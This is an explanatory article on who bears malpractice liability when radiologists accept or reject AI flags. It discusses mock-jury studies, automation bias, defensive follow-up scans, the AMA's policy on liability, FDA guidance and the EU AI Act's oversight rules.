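The difference between one reading and two is 22 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could be between about 11 and 33 points. When the radiologist read the scan first, blame returned to roughly the level without AI, but this comparison is less reliable because the figure without AI probably comes from the previous experiment.

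Participants probably gave the radiologist credit for looking twice, even though the patient didn't benefit because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie suggests that jurors may regard a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but that doesn't fit the story, because the radiologist rejected the AI's flag in both versions.

Reading the images before seeing the AI output may protect radiologists in court even if, as in the Milan experiment, it does little to stop them following wrong advice. But it takes extra time, and radiologists who want to rely on it in court must be able to prove they did it, for instance with a time stamp from before the output appeared.

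The earlier experiment was larger, with more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). It also included the case of a patient who died after a radiologist missed lung cancer on a CT scan. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family. In both cases, participants were more likely to decide against the radiologist if the AI had found the disease than if it had missed it too. Lead author Michael Bernstein concluded that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

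AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. This seems reasonable, because a jury normally hears about only one scan. In the example of 1,000 head scans, a trial would concern one of the four bleeds that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, and the jury would never see the 88 false alarms. A defence lawyer could point out that half of the software's flags are wrong and that the radiologist is right in 22 of every 23 rejections. If the software were very accurate, the same kind of evidence might help the patient instead.

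### What hypothetical cases leave out

Unlike people reading a short description, jurors in a real trial would usually hear expert witnesses argue about whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, and they would discuss the evidence with one another before deciding. AJMC (2026) notes that the *Nature Health* study can't predict real outcomes. The study also leaves open whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the disease too, which is when automation bias does the most damage.

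In all the cases reported from these experiments, the radiologist missed a disease. None involved a radiologist who accepted a false AI finding and so denied a stroke patient a drug she needed. Jurors might blame that radiologist too, or they might excuse the error because the radiologist followed the software. Researchers can't tell whether agreeing with AI is legally safer overall until they test both errors.

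There are few precedents on AI and malpractice in radiology, according to Bettelheim, so court decisions can't yet settle the question. There appears to be no publicly known case, decided or pending, about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag. That is weak evidence that the legal risk is small, since malpractice cases can take years and many end in undisclosed settlements.

It is also unclear how much weight a court would give professional guidance. The ACR cautions against using its standards in litigation and describes them as educational tools. But it also cites an Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called the guidelines of medical organisations useful for determining the standard of care. So despite the ACR's disclaimer, its communication standard could help a radiologist who phoned the physician and recorded the call, and a radiologist who did neither might have to explain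 why.

### Why agreeing with AI can seem safer

If radiologists expect more blame for missing a bleed that AI flagged, they have a reason to follow up flags they don't believe. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, two readers had already cited legal reasons for following up marks they doubted.

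The harm done by following up disputed flags depends on the disease. If the radiologist in the example ordered a repeat CT for each of the 92 disputed flags, 88 patients without a bleed would have another scan and a longer stay in the emergency department. That is 22 unnecessary scans for each bleed found, which some hospitals might accept for such a dangerous condition. Following up every disputed flag would be much harder to justify in breast screening, where most flags are false and the follow-up may mean a biopsy. For the stroke patient, the extra scan could delay the drug until it was too late to work.

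Radiologists who agreed with the software for fear of a lawsuit would also be a weaker check on it, because that fear would add to automation bias. Their agreement would also make the software look more accurate than it is in any comparison with signed reports, because some of those reports would match its findings only out of caution.

But accountability may also make radiologists check more carefully, as Dratsch suggested. Second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment already dismissed some correct flags, and radiologists who faced no consequences for rejecting a flag might dismiss more of them.

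The effect probably depends on what radiologists have to answer for. If they expect blame whenever they overrule a flag that turns out to be right, it is safest to agree with the AI. Checking the flagged area properly is safest if they expect blame for failing to examine it or to give a reason. The mock-jury results offer some support for the second approach, since participants were more lenient towards the radiologist who followed the more thorough procedure.

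In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of lobbying for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. According to Bettelheim, it wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

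Making vendors liable wouldn't help the radiologist who missed the bleed, because the software correctly flagged it. A law protecting doctors who reject AI advice would help, but if it covered every rejection, it would also protect a radiologist who never looked at the flagged area. A narrower law could protect only doctors who recorded their reason for disagreeing. Disclosing performance data is easier to support because it would give jurors the error rates that made study participants more lenient, and hospitals could use the data too.

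Most of the blame now seems to fall on doctors. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers say this is because doctors appear to be in control of the technology. The ACR's AI standard likewise places responsibility and liability for care on practices and their physicians.

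### What US and European rules require

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* lists four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

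A program that looks for brain bleeds fails the first condition, so it remains a medical device. But the new guidance allows an exemption for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey that the FDA would have regulated such software under its 2022 guidance. He also warned that doctors might not catch a wrong recommendation. If the software left out the sentence about the calcium and recommended treatment for a bleed, the radiologist would have to notice the mistake before signing.

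The guidance isn't binding, and the fourth condition concerns what the software is designed to allow. It doesn't require a doctor to carry out the review or a hospital to provide time for it, and it doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

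Hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk requirements, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, such as the bleed detector, and in other products already covered by separate EU safety rules. Until then, the EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply.

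Even when the oversight duty takes effect, it won't settle who is responsible for a missed bleed. Gitau points out that the Act doesn't divide responsibility between the clinician who accepted a result, the developer and the hospital. He recommends that doctors explicitly confirm AI findings before these enter the medical record, and that developers make it easy to disagree. If a radiologist can accept a flag with one click but has to type a reason to reject it, agreeing is quicker, which matters most when the radiologist is busy. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference, but it would add a few seconds for every flag the radiologist accepts.
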